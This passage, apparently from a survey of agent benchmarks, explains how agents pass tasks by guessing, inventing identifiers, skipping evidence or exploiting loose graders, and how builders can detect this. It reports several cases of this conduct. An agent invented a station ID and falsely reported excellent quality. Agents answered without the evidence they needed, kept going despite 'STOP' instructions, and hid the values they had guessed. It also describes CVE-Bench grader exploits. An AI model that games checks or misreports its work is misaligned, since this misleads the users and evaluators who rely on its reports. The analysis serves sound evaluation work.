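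Reliable success could come from a shared habit of guessing the same value, though Pu and colleagues take it as a sign that the agent inferred the missing detail. The ticket task in MultiVerse shows that agents can agree on a choice that nothing in the apps supports, since no attempt closed the wrong ticket.

Five models attempted tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, with one detail missing from each task and nobody to ask. They passed 44.7 to 60.5% of the tasks at least once in three tries. These pass rates don't measure how often the models guessed correctly, because three tries favour a guesser and the researchers chose the mix of easy and hard missing details. A pass also required only 75% of the checkpoints, so an agent could get the missing detail wrong and still pass. When the agents could ask a simulated user, the pass rates rose by 10.6 to 31.6 percentage points, which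 suggests that guessing was a poor substitute for asking.

### Arguments that no tool or check reads

An invented value can also pass because nothing uses it. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared what tools in four benchmarks are supposed to do with what their code does. They confirmed seven defects across 34 tools that are meant to change something, and a flaw in one benchmark's grader. They then traced whether each defect could affect a score.

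| Benchmark and tool | Defect | Effect on scoring |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench, all writes to patient records | Reports success but changes no record | Changes what the score means on all 150 action tasks |
| τ²-bench telecom, adding mobile data | Doesn't check that the phone line is active | Rewards the error on runs built to trigger it |
| τ²-bench airline, cancelling a booking | Never releases the seats | No changed verdict found |
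| AgentDojo, editing a scheduled payment | Ignores a request to stop the payment recurring | No changed verdict found |
| AgentDojo, renting a car | Drops the end time but repeats it in the success message | None, because no task uses the tool |
| AgentDojo, inviting someone to Slack | Never reads the email address | Not traced |
| MM-ToolSandbox, listing Venmo activity | Drops the requested sort order | Not traced, because the researchers had no access to the grading code |

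The Slack tool is the clearest example of an ignored argument. According to its description, it sends an invitation to the given address, but the code never uses the address. An agent could invent one and get the same result, and a check of the simulated workspace couldn't detect this because the address isn't recorded there. An agent could therefore get credit it didn't earn, but Bellibatlu and colleagues didn't establish that any agent has.

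The effect on scores is clearest in MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated patient-record system. When an agent sends a write, the tool returns a message that the request "executed successfully", but no code performs the write. The benchmark's paper documents this simplification, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. The grader looks for the success message and checks the contents of the request. On 90 of the 150 action tasks it also reads the live records for other purposes, but it never looks for the record the write should have produced. The score therefore shows only whether the agent wrote the right request. An invented value can still fail, because the grader checks the request's contents.

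In the τ²-bench telecom tasks, an agent can pass even if it wrongly assumes that a line is active. The tool's description says that a line must be active before the agent adds data to it, but a programmer had disabled the check. In one test, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. To test whether the evaluator would detect this error, Bellibatlu and colleagues took the reference solutions of 1,120 tasks, suspended the line just before the data purchase and reactivated it afterwards. The evaluator gave all 1,120 runs full marks, but after the researchers repaired the tool, none of the runs received full marks. None of the original reference solutions buys data for an inactive line. The experiment shows that the evaluator can reward this mistake, but it doesn't show that agents often make it.

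A defect in a tool may leave scores unchanged, as in the airline cancellation. The benchmark runs the reference solution with the same faulty tool, so the unreleased seats are missing from both databases and the comparison still works.

Evaluation designers can also leave a value unchecked on purpose. In the bakery task, the order sheet has a column for the deposit, but the user never says whether the customer has paid. The reference solution has "YES", a successful agent wrote "PENDING", and the check accepted both. This is reasonable, since rejecting either would penalise the agent for something it couldn't know. But it also means an agent can put an unsupported claim in the customer's order and still pass.

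An evaluator can miss far more if the check covers only the finished work. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and blurred or removed the rules about what the agent was allowed to do. They scored completion and compliance with the original rules separately over 20,160 runs, which also included tasks with other kinds of gap. When the rules were blurred or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance fell by 73.0. A check on completion alone would have recorded almost no difference. The agents carried on as if they had permission, but they weren't necessarily reckless, because in half of these variants the rule was absent and they may have had no way to know about it.

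### Invented identifiers and empty results

Outside benchmarks there is often no answer key, so an invented value can do damage without anyone noticing. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent at Siemens Digital Industries Software that answered questions about a simulated factory. When a user asked about quality problems at the bonding station, the agent, which ran on Qwen3-32B, searched for a station called "BOND-1". The search returned nothing because the station's real identifier was S4. The agent concluded that the station had no failures and reported that its quality was excellent, although S4 had the highest rate of quality reports on the line that week.

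Chethan then tested the same model on 72 ordinary questions, twelve for each of six simulated industries. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model made up 31 of the 72 identifiers, or 43%. In 14 cases it guessed one that matched. There were also 27 empty results. Chethan attributes these to made-up identifiers in the paper's text but counts them separately in the results table, so it isn't clear how many of them came from made-up identifiers.

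A benchmark could easily pass the agent that searched for BOND-1. If the question is how many failures the station had and the key is zero, an agent that searches for a nonexistent station gets an empty list and answers correctly. This resembles the WebArena questions whose key is "N/A", except that the agent has called a tool and its answer looks researched. The environment could prevent this by returning an error for an unknown station.

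Chethan replaced the free text with a list of valid identifiers, each with information about what it referred to. The model then invented none and answered all 72 questions correctly. Chethan acknowledges that the list alone would probably have removed most of the errors. The list prevents fabrication but not guessing, since an agent that doesn't know which station does the bonding still has a one-in-six chance of picking it from a list of six. It also makes wrong choices harder for an evaluator to detect, because every choice is a valid identifier.

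### When filling a gap is the right thing to do

People leave things out of requests all the time, and they expect an assistant to fill in the obvious parts. An agent that asked about every missing detail would be tiresome. Pu and colleagues list the costs of a question: it interrupts the user, holds up the work and, if it happens too often, wears down the user's trust. They argue that an agent should ask when the information is worth more than these costs. A simple version of that rule is to ask when

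chance of a wrong value × cost of acting on it > cost of asking

If Mia's agent picks one of her three reservations at random, it has a two-in-three chance of moving the wrong trip, so it should check the reservations first and ask her if they don't show which one she means. If the missing value is which index to use for a question about the stock market, a wrong choice wastes a few seconds of the user's time.

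Whether a default choice is good behaviour or a violation could also depend on the agent's instructions. MultiVerse instructs the agent to "infer intent and proceed" without asking in single-turn tasks, but to ask instead of guessing in multi-turn tasks.

So the objection is right that filling a gap isn't always a fault. It depends on what supports the value and whether the user can see it. When the evidence points to one value, as with the only draft order that qualified for personal delivery, the agent should get credit for working it out, because that is part of the job the task was meant to test. A useful test is whether different evidence would have led the agent to a different value. If it would have chosen the same order whatever the email contained, it was following a habit.

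If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the agent can still choose a default and say so. "I took this to mean the S&P 500" gives the user an answer and a chance to correct it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long research tasks, uses an LLM to sort each response by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. The labels describe what the user can see, so an agent that noticed the gap and said nothing gets the same label as one that never noticed. This is reasonable because the user is equally uninformed in both cases.

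Telling the user about an assumption is most useful before the agent acts on it. In 46 of the 248 passes in MultiVerse, the agent offered to change the value after it had acted. That may be good enough for a playlist, but not for an email the agent has already sent.

The agent that recorded one bread roll and one croissant guessed the quantities and didn't tell the user. Its closing message said it had added both items to the tracker, checked the new entries and texted the customer. The message didn't mention the quantities, so the user had nothing to correct. If the customer had wanted one of each, the check would have accepted those quantities, even though the agent would have behaved no better.

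Disclosure also has to use terms the user can check. If Mia's agent asks only whether to change AIXC49, she may say yes without knowing which trip that is. If it asks whether to move her Seattle trip, she can answer, but she can't tell whether AIXC49 is that trip. The agent has to open the reservation to find out.

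## Can an agent get the answer right without looking?

Mia Li's agent skipped one lookup when it took AIXC49 from her profile. An agent can also skip the whole investigation a task was meant to require and still pass. It may already know the answer from its training, or guess correctly from a few possible answers. A fixed routine may be enough in a very regular environment.

### Three rates for the same answer

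*EVIDENT* uses live websites to test whether an agent can get the answer right without looking. Its 220 requests, 70 in English and 150 in Korean, are of three kinds. In semantic tasks, the agent has to match everyday words to the site's own labels. In contextual tasks, it has to work out what the user's situation requires, as when someone with a tiny apartment wants furniture for an occasional overnight guest. In visual tasks, the answer depends on a badge, a photo or the layout of the page.

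Instead of writing an answer key, annotators listed the facts that an agent has to see on the site before it can justify an answer. For the guest furniture, one of these facts is that the item can serve as a bed. Their guidelines were to include a fact if the answer would be a "lucky guess" without it. Different answers can satisfy a list because it doesn't specify a product or a route through the site. When two annotators independently wrote lists for the same 50 tasks, a third judged the lists equivalent on 48.

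Each run gets three values, each of them 0 or 1. The first, *s*, is 1 if the answer completes the user's request. The second, *e*, is 1 if the agent's screenshots contain all the required facts. The third, *g*, is 1 if the evidence supports the answer's core claims. The three rates are averages over all tasks:

task success rate = average of s

evidence success rate = average of s × e

grounded success rate = average of s × e × g

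The gap between the first two rates is the share of runs that succeeded without the required evidence. The gap between the last two is the share of runs in which the agent saw the evidence but added core claims that the evidence didn't support.

One of the English tasks shows how this works. A user with five years in finance and no technical background wants a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate on Coursera, a website for online courses. The agent has to see four facts:

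- The program's description or curriculum covers data analytics.
- The program suits beginners or requires no technical experience.
- It awards a certificate.
- The page confirms its title and provider.

The agent waited on the home page twice, for five seconds each time, and then recommended the Google Data Analytics Professional Certificate. It never searched the site or opened a course page. Its long answer described lessons on spreadsheets, SQL and Tableau and explained why the program suited someone from finance. A course card on the home page showed the title, the provider and the words "Professional Certificate", but nothing on the screen described the lessons or who the program suited.

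The answer completes the request, so *s* = 1, but *e* = 0 and *g* = 0. The run therefore counts as 1 towards task success, 1 × 0 = 0 towards evidence success and 1 × 0 × 0 = 0 towards grounded success.

### How often agents skipped the evidence

The researchers ran six agents. Three used the commercial models Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the other three used small open models. All figures are percentages.

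| Agent | English: task | English: evidence | English: grounded | Korean: task | Korean: evidence | Korean: grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1 | 70.0 | 55.7 | 81.3 | 70.7 | 45.3 |
| Claude | 80.0 | 57.1 | 35.7 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT | 70.0 | 61.4 | 51.4 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 27.3 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 57.1 | 51.4 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Fara-7B | 57.1 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
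| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54.3 | 35.7 | 22.9 | 24.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |

On the English tasks, Claude scores ten points higher than GPT on task success but does worse on both of the other rates. Across both languages, Claude lacked the required evidence in about 64 of its 167 successful runs, or 38%, compared with about 19% for GPT and 15% for Gemini. Gemini more often saw the evidence and then claimed more than the evidence supported.

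Claude succeeded without the evidence most often on the harder kinds of task, in 37% of contextual runs and 29% of visual runs. The contextual figure is similar in both languages. The visual figure comes mostly from the Korean tasks, where it was 38%, compared with 9% in English. The Korean and English tasks use different websites, so the language itself may not have caused the difference.

These figures depend on an LLM judge, Qwen3-VL-235B. It takes notes on what each screenshot shows, matches them to the required facts and the agent's claims, and then decides what the notes support. Its verdict matched that of human annotators on 91.3% of 126 runs. Agreement dropped to between 58 and 72% when the judge worked from the screenshots without notes.

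The judge is less reliable on visual tasks, where it agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, so Claude's 29% on those tasks is less certain than its 37%. In one run the agent correctly described a table from its photo, but the judge rejected the description because its own notes had left out the table's shape. The judge can also be too strict about where evidence comes from. In another run, the agent used a weather site's search box and reported that Oklahoma City had no active storm warnings. The human annotator accepted that answer, but the judge failed it because the agent hadn't opened the city's alerts page.

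Three annotators also reviewed 27 Gemini runs that the judge had flagged as succeeding without the evidence, and all three agreed with the judge on 25. So the judge flagged few Gemini runs wrongly, but the review couldn't show how many it should have flagged and didn't.

A bigger limitation is that *s* doesn't establish that an answer is true, because the judge has no reference answer. If the agent skipped the evidence, the judge can only decide whether the answer looks complete and plausible, so some of Claude's 64 unsupported successes may be wrong.

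Telling the agent not to rely on its own knowledge helped a little. With that instruction, Gemini's task success on the English tasks fell from 87.1% to 71.4%, while its evidence success fell only from 70.0% to 64.3%. The share of its successes that had the required evidence therefore rose from 80% to 90%, mostly because the agent gave fewer unsupported answers, not because it found the evidence more often.

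An agent has less room to answer from general knowledge when the request specifies exactly where to go. The researchers also tried tasks from Online Mind2Web, another web benchmark, where most requests name a particular page or action. Task success was 43.1% and evidence success was 41.3%, a gap of 1.8 percentage points.

### A short list of verdicts

When there are only a few possible answers, an agent can guess the whole answer as easily as Mia's reservation number. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on moderation and customer-service cases in which the first page often suggests the wrong decision. The decisive evidence is on another page, such as an order history or a related article.

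On the Wikipedia cases, the agents rarely left the starting page, yet they scored between 41 and 62% on their decisions. The four possible verdicts are approve, flag, revert and escalate. An exact match earns 1 point, and an acceptable alternative earns 0.8. If every case had one acceptable alternative, an agent that chose at random would average (1 + 0.8) ÷ 4, or 45%. A score in this range is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent investigated.

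The agents' decisions scored higher than their stated reasoning in 22 of 24 combinations of model and case type. Of the 2,424 runs, 12.6% contained made-up facts.

On the shopping cases, hints about where to look raised the share of required pages that agents visited by 16.0 percentage points and their decision scores by 11.4 points. On the Wikipedia cases, hints raised the investigation score by only 3.2 points and left the average decision score unchanged.

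### A routine that finds the bowl

An agent can also succeed with very little looking if objects are usually in the same places. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household games, with tasks such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent gets a description of what it can see and a list of the actions it can take.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a simple script called Patrol to play these games. The script counts where each kind of object lay in the training games and visits the most likely places first. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there. After finding the object, it runs a fixed sequence, such as take, clean and place. In one game it tried cabinets 6, 5 and 4, found the bowl in cabinet 4, and finished in ten steps.

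Patrol solved all 134 of the "unseen" games that ALFWorld reserves for evaluation. The benchmark's hand-coded expert, which can access hidden information about the game's state, solved 90.3%. A high score on ALFWorld therefore requires little more than a good search order and the ability to recognise the object.

The agent can recognise the object without reading the description, because the list of actions includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the bowl is there. A version of Patrol that read only this list also solved all 134 games. When Chen and Chen added false "take" actions to the list at every stop, that version solved only 18.7% of the games, while the version that read the descriptions still solved them all.

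They then made the same changes for six open language models, in a set of tests they call LOOKOUT. The strongest model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success.

| What the agent received | Unseen games solved |
|---|---|
| Normal descriptions and action list | 91.8% |
| Empty descriptions, normal action list | 74.6% |
| Normal descriptions, false "take" actions in the list | 83.6% |
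| Empty descriptions, false "take" actions in the list | 23.9% |
| Normal game plus a true hint about the object's location | 99.3% |
| Normal game plus a false hint | 64.9% |

The agent solved 74.6% of the games without descriptions, but the action list still revealed where the object was. With no descriptions and a misleading list, it solved only 23.9%. The agent depended on information from the game, but it could get most of what it needed from either the descriptions or the action list.

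Removing the list altogether also removes the exact names that the game accepts, and no agent solved any games without it. The strongest agent asked to go to "coffee table 1", which the game calls "coffeetable 1".

Chen and Chen also tested single decisions. They saved 1,376 moments from games that the expert had solved and edited the description, the list or both, so that the right next action changed. For example, they added the missing object to a cabinet that the expert had found empty. They measured how far the agent followed each edit:

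responsiveness = ±(probability of the affected action after the edit − its probability before)

The sign is positive if the edit should make the action more likely and negative if it should make it less likely. An agent that follows the edit completely scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. The strongest agent averaged 0.50 for edits to the description and 0.25 for edits to the list. A smaller agent trained with the same method averaged 0.24 and 0.44. The strongest agent therefore responded more to the description and the smaller one more to the list, a difference that their success rates could not have revealed.

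The false hint lowered the strongest agent's score by 26.9 percentage points. The agent went to the named place first in every unseen game, which was sensible because people normally believe the hints they give. In many games it didn't recover, although a wrong first stop should use up only a few steps. Patrol needed 9.7 steps on average and the limit was 50, so the agent had plenty of time to look elsewhere.

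The agent was also poor at noticing when its own actions failed. In another test, each attempt to handle an object had a 30% chance of failing, in which case the game reported "Nothing happens." The agent repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of the games, because it discovered the problem later, when the next action it wanted wasn't available. As a result, it took 7.4 extra steps per game, which the success rate doesn't reflect.

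All six models were small, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and their training had included no false lists or silent failures. Current frontier models may read much more carefully. The closest evidence about a newer model comes from *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which removed the task instead of the observations. It replaced the task text with "xxxx" at saved moments in ALFWorld games and allowed the model to ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol took an action anyway in 81.3% of its responses. The rate was 99.7% when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, and 28.9% when it still had a choice to make.

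This result suggests that stronger models also continue a familiar routine without checking that it serves the user. It doesn't measure how often agents pass undeservedly, since nobody can pass a task called "xxxx". It also isn't evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol ignores what it sees, because the model's actions depended heavily on its surroundings.

### Answers after the tools are gone

Another way to find out whether a task requires looking is to remove the tools that an agent would look with. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* did this with tasks from four tool-use benchmarks, including τ-bench. The researchers ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on the original tasks, kept the successful runs, and removed every tool that all of those runs had used:

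tools to remove = tools in run 1 ∩ tools in run 2 ∩ tools in run 3

This produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 268 were. Agents had instructions to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing and not to replace it with their own knowledge. The nine models nevertheless continued on between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the tasks, averaged over the four benchmarks.

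The study also lists how many of the impossible tasks each model "correctly completed", from 223 for GPT-5.5 to 678 for Qwen3.5-9B. Each count equals the number of tasks on which the model failed to stop, so the counts probably include every run that continued, whether or not its output was correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, gets credit for 106 of the 107 τ-bench tasks with missing tools, although it solved only 17% of the original tasks with all the tools available. The study therefore doesn't give a usable rate of accepted outputs.

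The researchers' manual check has a similar weakness. In 91 of the 100 supposed successes they read, the agent had called none of the required tools, but the researchers had removed all of those tools, so it couldn't have. The check does add that the agents usually went straight to an answer. If nobody had verified the outputs, some of those answers may have been confident mistakes.

Memorisation, the explanation they suggest, is plausible, because all four benchmarks are public and their answers may have been in the training data. But the study didn't test it, and a lucky guess isn't the only other way to answer without the missing tool:

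- The model may know the answer from general knowledge. It can define a common word without a dictionary tool, even if it has never seen the benchmark.
- The request may already contain the value. The annotators found two τ-bench tasks like this among the 15 that turned out not to be impossible.
- Another tool may do the same job. This was the problem in eight of the 15, including one where the agent had lost a dictionary but still had a wiki and a search engine.

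Memorisation also can't explain a pass if the missing tool is the one that changes the database. An agent may remember which flight Mia should end up on, but it can't move her to that flight without a tool for changing flights.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) directly tests what a model remembers about tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It gives the model a task's ID and a few pieces of the problem description, then reveals more of the description round by round, without showing any of the code. If the model names the files that need changing or reproduces part of the actual fix, that is much better evidence of memorisation than an answer that happens to be correct.

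An evaluator can also change the right answer to check whether an agent looked. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) compared agents that could find the correct answer in a source with agents that found a matched wrong answer in the same place. Scores were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer, so success depended on the value itself and not just on having an extra source. The paper studied answers that agents find during a test, but a similar swap would work for answers they remember. If an evaluator changes a price in the database and the agent still gives the old one, the agent didn't look it up.

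### When is a correct answer enough?

For stable, well-documented facts, it doesn't matter how an agent reached a correct answer. If someone asks when a famous treaty was signed and the model can answer correctly from memory, a web search only makes them wait.

*EVIDENT* responds that its tasks require information such as prices and availability, which a model can't confirm from memory. This argument is strong for the storm warnings in Oklahoma City but weaker for the Coursera certificate, because whether a well-known course suits beginners doesn't change from day to day. The agent's recommendation there was probably sound. The paper acknowledges that its criterion is strict and may give too little credit to answers that combine evidence with common sense. A low evidence success rate means that an agent left a lot unchecked, some of which may not have needed checking.

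How much an agent can rely on memory depends on how fast the fact changes. If a fact has the same chance of changing every month, and doesn't change back, then:

chance that the memory is still right = (1 − monthly chance of change)^(age of the memory in months)

If a model's information is a year old, a fact with a 0.1% chance of changing each month is still right about 99% of the time, while a price with a 10% chance of changing each month is still right about 28% of the time.

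Private records are different, because nothing in the model's training data can show whether Mia Li holds a basic economy ticket. If most customers can change their tickets, an agent that always says "yes, you can change it" will still usually be right, but it will be wrong for every customer whose ticket can't be changed under the rule.

An agent also needs to look up what a source says, even when the underlying fact is stable. In another run from the same study, a user asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent reached only a page of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout". It then reported that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, though nothing it had read supported that claim about WebMD.

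The objection also overlooks that an evaluator uses a benchmark to predict how an agent will do on other questions, while a user wants this answer to be right. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents without search tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions meant to require long web searches. Depending on the model, agents still answered about 20 to 45% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries, so a correct answer may not show how an agent will do on a question it has to search for. The paper notes that the questions didn't necessarily leak into the training data, because a model with broad enough knowledge could answer them anyway.

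They then wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on a little-known fact published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the scores were 28 to 43%, compared with 51 to 77% on BrowseComp. The new questions weren't harder for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried.

The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 beat DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp, 68.0% to 51.4%, but lost on the new questions, 33.9% to 37.6%. Someone who chose GLM for its BrowseComp score and used it to research recent events would have picked the weaker model, even though every answer counted in that score was correct.

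Requiring an agent to search doesn't guarantee that it will use what it finds. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool-use failures, treats skipping a tool and ignoring its result as separate faults. In the four models that *LiveBrowseComp* examined for this, supporting evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer less than a third of the time. Searching can even lower accuracy. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of questions correctly with no tools, but only 8.0% when it could search a collection with all the supporting documents removed. Irrelevant results often led it away from a right answer it had in memory.

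An agent shouldn't have to look up everything, and it shouldn't drop a well-supported belief because one search found nothing. But unchecked claims, like assumed values, are safer if the agent says it hasn't checked them. If the Coursera agent had said that it hadn't opened the course page, it would still have failed on evidence success, but the user would have known to read the requirements before paying for the course.

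## How can a benchmark be tested for passes that need no skill?

Before scoring any model, a benchmark's builder can run agents that clearly lack the skill the tasks are meant to measure. If a script that can't read a booking passes a task about bookings, the task or its check is faulty. Most of these tests need no language model, so they cost little, and it makes sense to run the simplest ones first.

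### The reference solution and the untouched start

A task's checks should fail on the untouched starting state and pass on the reference solution. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, included a task only if each check failed on the unmodified code and passed with the reference solution in place. All 200 pairs of tasks met this condition, so an empty patch shouldn't pass any of them.

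The builder can then damage a correct run to test whether the check fails it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) did this with recorded runs from τ-bench. A passing run got full marks when the researchers replayed it unchanged and zero when they corrupted one database write. A run with a wrong answer string also got zero. The τ-bench check therefore catches wrong values, but it can't fail an empty run on a task that has no values to get wrong.

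The same study counted 5 such tasks among the 115 retail tasks, while Zhu and colleagues reported 6%, or 7 tasks. The two teams may have used different versions of the code. Publishing a list of the affected tasks along with the percentage would settle such questions and show other users which tasks to repair.

### Scripts that can't do the task

Four simple agents expose different faults:

- **No action:** If the no-action agent passes, the answer key matches the starting state or the check accepts an empty answer.
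- **Fixed reply:** The script answers every request with the same sentence, such as "I can't help with that", or hands every customer to a human. If it passes, the check gives credit for a refusal without asking what it was based on.
- **Random valid actions:** The script picks from the permitted actions at random. It exposes tasks with few options, and scores that reward an agent just for finishing.
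- **A model without tools:** The model reads the request and answers. It exposes answers that a model can get from memory, from general knowledge or from the wording of the request, as *LiveBrowseComp* found when it took away agents' search tools.

*MultiVerse* ran an agent that called no tools and always sent the same uninformative reply. The agent passed none of 397 tasks, partly because a judge compares its closing message with a reference answer even when a request only asks for information and nothing in the apps should change. *MultiVerse* also assessed five similar benchmarks, including AppWorld and GAIA2, and found that none reported a result for such an agent.

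For random actions, the best example is CogArena, which Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, built from ten psychology experiments that an agent completes in a web browser. Its score has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

score = 100 × (0.15 × completion + 0.35 × accuracy + 0.50 × behaviour)

Behaviour measures whether the agent's data show patterns that people reliably produce, such as better recall of items early in a list. The researchers wrote an agent that presses a random valid key on every trial and ran it ten times on each experiment. Over those 100 sessions it averaged 1.000 for completion, 0.159 for accuracy and 0.184 for behaviour, with a mean score of 31.31.

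More than half of the random agent's score, an average of 16.6 points, is credit for finishing the experiments. Completion is worth 15 points on eight of them and about 23 on the other two, which have no accuracy score. None of the four models in the main study finished as often as the random agent.

Kimi K2.5 scored 44.2, only 13 points above the floor set by random key presses. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 26.4, below that floor, mostly because it abandoned many experiments. It averaged 48.3 in the 41 sessions that produced enough data to measure its behaviour.

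A score below the floor can also come from a consistent mistake. In one experiment, the agent harvests a patch and decides when to leave for a fresh one. The four models averaged between 24.9 and 30.2, below the random agent's 32.6, because they almost never left a patch, while the random agent sometimes did.

The random agent also exposed bad scoring rules. After its first run, Fernandez and colleagues changed four rules that it had passed too easily:

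- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, one rule had given credit for any cooperation at all. The new rule requires the agent to cooperate more than half the time after its opponent has cooperated.
- In a game about combining elements, two rules became stricter, so that an agent has to find more new combinations and repeat itself less than random play does.
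- The researchers dropped a third rule in that game, because random play produced the pattern it looked for.

The random agent now scores zero for behaviour in the element game. Across all ten experiments, it passes each behavioural rule in fewer than half of its sessions. Scores from before and after changes like these can't be compared, so the researchers rescored every session with one version of the code.

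A script that makes random choices needs enough runs. If it has a one-in-six chance of passing a task, ten runs will often miss the problem:

chance of no pass in ten runs = (5/6)^10 ≈ 16%

Random actions are also a poor test of long tasks. A script that made random calls would almost never change Mia Li's flight correctly, so its score of zero would not show that one step is easy to guess. A better script for such tasks copies the reference solution but picks one value at random from the candidates an agent would see. On Mia's task, it would fetch her profile, pick one of the three reservations at random and do everything else correctly, so it would pass a third of the time.

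Builders can also take evidence away from a real model, as Chen and Chen did when they emptied the descriptions in ALFWorld. If the agent still passes, it didn't need that evidence. A drop in score is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. Fernandez and colleagues removed the screenshots from four of their experiments, leaving only the page's text, and scores fell by 31 to 53%. These drops don't prove that the models had been looking at the pictures. The score for recognising pictures fell by 43%, but the score for spotting phishing emails fell by 49%, even though the emails were still there as text. The researchers think the models mostly used screenshots to find their way around the page.

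### Answer keys that are too easy to match

Scripts find only the shortcuts their writers thought of, so the builder should also read through the answer keys. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 43 items, five of which directly concern guessing and doing nothing.

| Item | What it requires | Example that fails | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| O.b.2 | Listing every possible answer doesn't work | A τ-bench task whose key is text from the database, so a reply containing the whole database passes | Have the agent submit its answer in a separate field, and compare the whole field |
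| O.b.3 | The required text is too complex to guess | A τ-bench task whose key is "4" | Ask for the details behind the number |
| O.g.3 | A trivial change, or none, can't produce the right final state | A refund request for a non-refundable ticket, whose key is the unchanged database | Have the agent record its decision and the ticket type in the database |
| O.h.2 | Random guessing rarely succeeds | A moderation case with four possible verdicts | Ask which page settles the case as well |
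| R.13 | The builder reports the score of a trivial agent | The original τ-bench results, which include no such score | Run a no-action agent and publish its score |

The moderation cases come from Sakib and colleagues' study of web agents, which Zhu and colleagues didn't assess. The repair for these cases is to require both the verdict and the page that settles the case. If that page could be any of ten, an agent guessing both would be right once in 40 tries instead of once in four.

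Exact comparison, the first repair in the table, can reject a good answer that is worded differently, so the request has to specify the format.

The checklist also advises builders to investigate tasks that agents find surprisingly easy. Zhu and colleagues did this with CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug, and found that an agent could pass by contacting the server directly. Preventing this lowered success rates by 10%.

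Another CVE-Bench check treated a "SLEEP" command in the database log as a sign that an attack had worked. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran it, and this inflated scores by 32.5%. A no-action run would not have revealed either fault, because the agent had to do something to pass, though not the task itself.

A benchmark can pass an item on the checklist even if some of its tasks would fail it. The MultiVerse researchers judged that all six benchmarks they assessed, including their own, had keys complex enough to prevent guessing. Yet in ten of the researchers' own attempts, agents passed with a made-up value. Three of the six benchmarks failed the item on whether an agent can pass by listing every answer.

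### Two versions of the same task

A capable model can pass by guessing well even when a simple script scores zero. In MultiVerse, the fixed reply passed nothing, but real agents passed 248 times without asking the user for the missing value. Most of those passes came from habits that no simple script has, such as closing the more recently updated of two support tickets.

A builder can catch such habits by changing only the hidden fact. In the ticket task, the simulated user would want the other ticket closed. The apps would look the same, so an agent that closed the recent ticket without asking would now fail.

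Mia's task could have three versions, each making a different one of her reservations the Seattle trip. An agent that always picks the same reservation would pass one of the three. More generally, if a task has *k* candidates and each is correct in one version, an agent that always makes the same choice passes 1/*k* of the versions. It can never pass two versions with different correct answers, so if the benchmark gives credit only for passing two such versions together, the agent gets no credit.

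An agent that chooses at random can do slightly better. With *k* equally likely candidates, it passes both of two given versions 1/*k*² of the time, or one time in nine for Mia's reservations.

There is also a limit that holds for any pattern of guessing. An agent that never discovers the changed fact behaves the same way in both versions. Suppose it gives the first version's answer with probability *p* and the second version's answer with probability *q*. It can't give both answers in the same run, so *p* + *q* is at most 1, and therefore:

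chance of passing both versions = *p* × *q* ≤ 1/4

If the agent has to pass each version three times in separate runs, the limit drops to (1/4)³, or about 1.6%.

The same method works for tasks where nothing should change, as with the economy and basic economy versions of Mia's task. The no-action script passed 19 of the original airline tasks in τ-bench. If each of those had a partner that required a change, the script would pass half of the 38 tasks, but it would never pass both tasks in a pair.

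*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs like this. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask a question in the other. The two versions differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the models scored below 50%.

Only 97 of these pairs test whether an agent investigates, because it has to use a tool to discover the problem. In the other 166, the reason to hold back is visible in the request or the list of tools, so an agent can get both versions right without looking anything up. A builder who wants to know whether agents check the facts should put the change where agents can find it only by using a tool.

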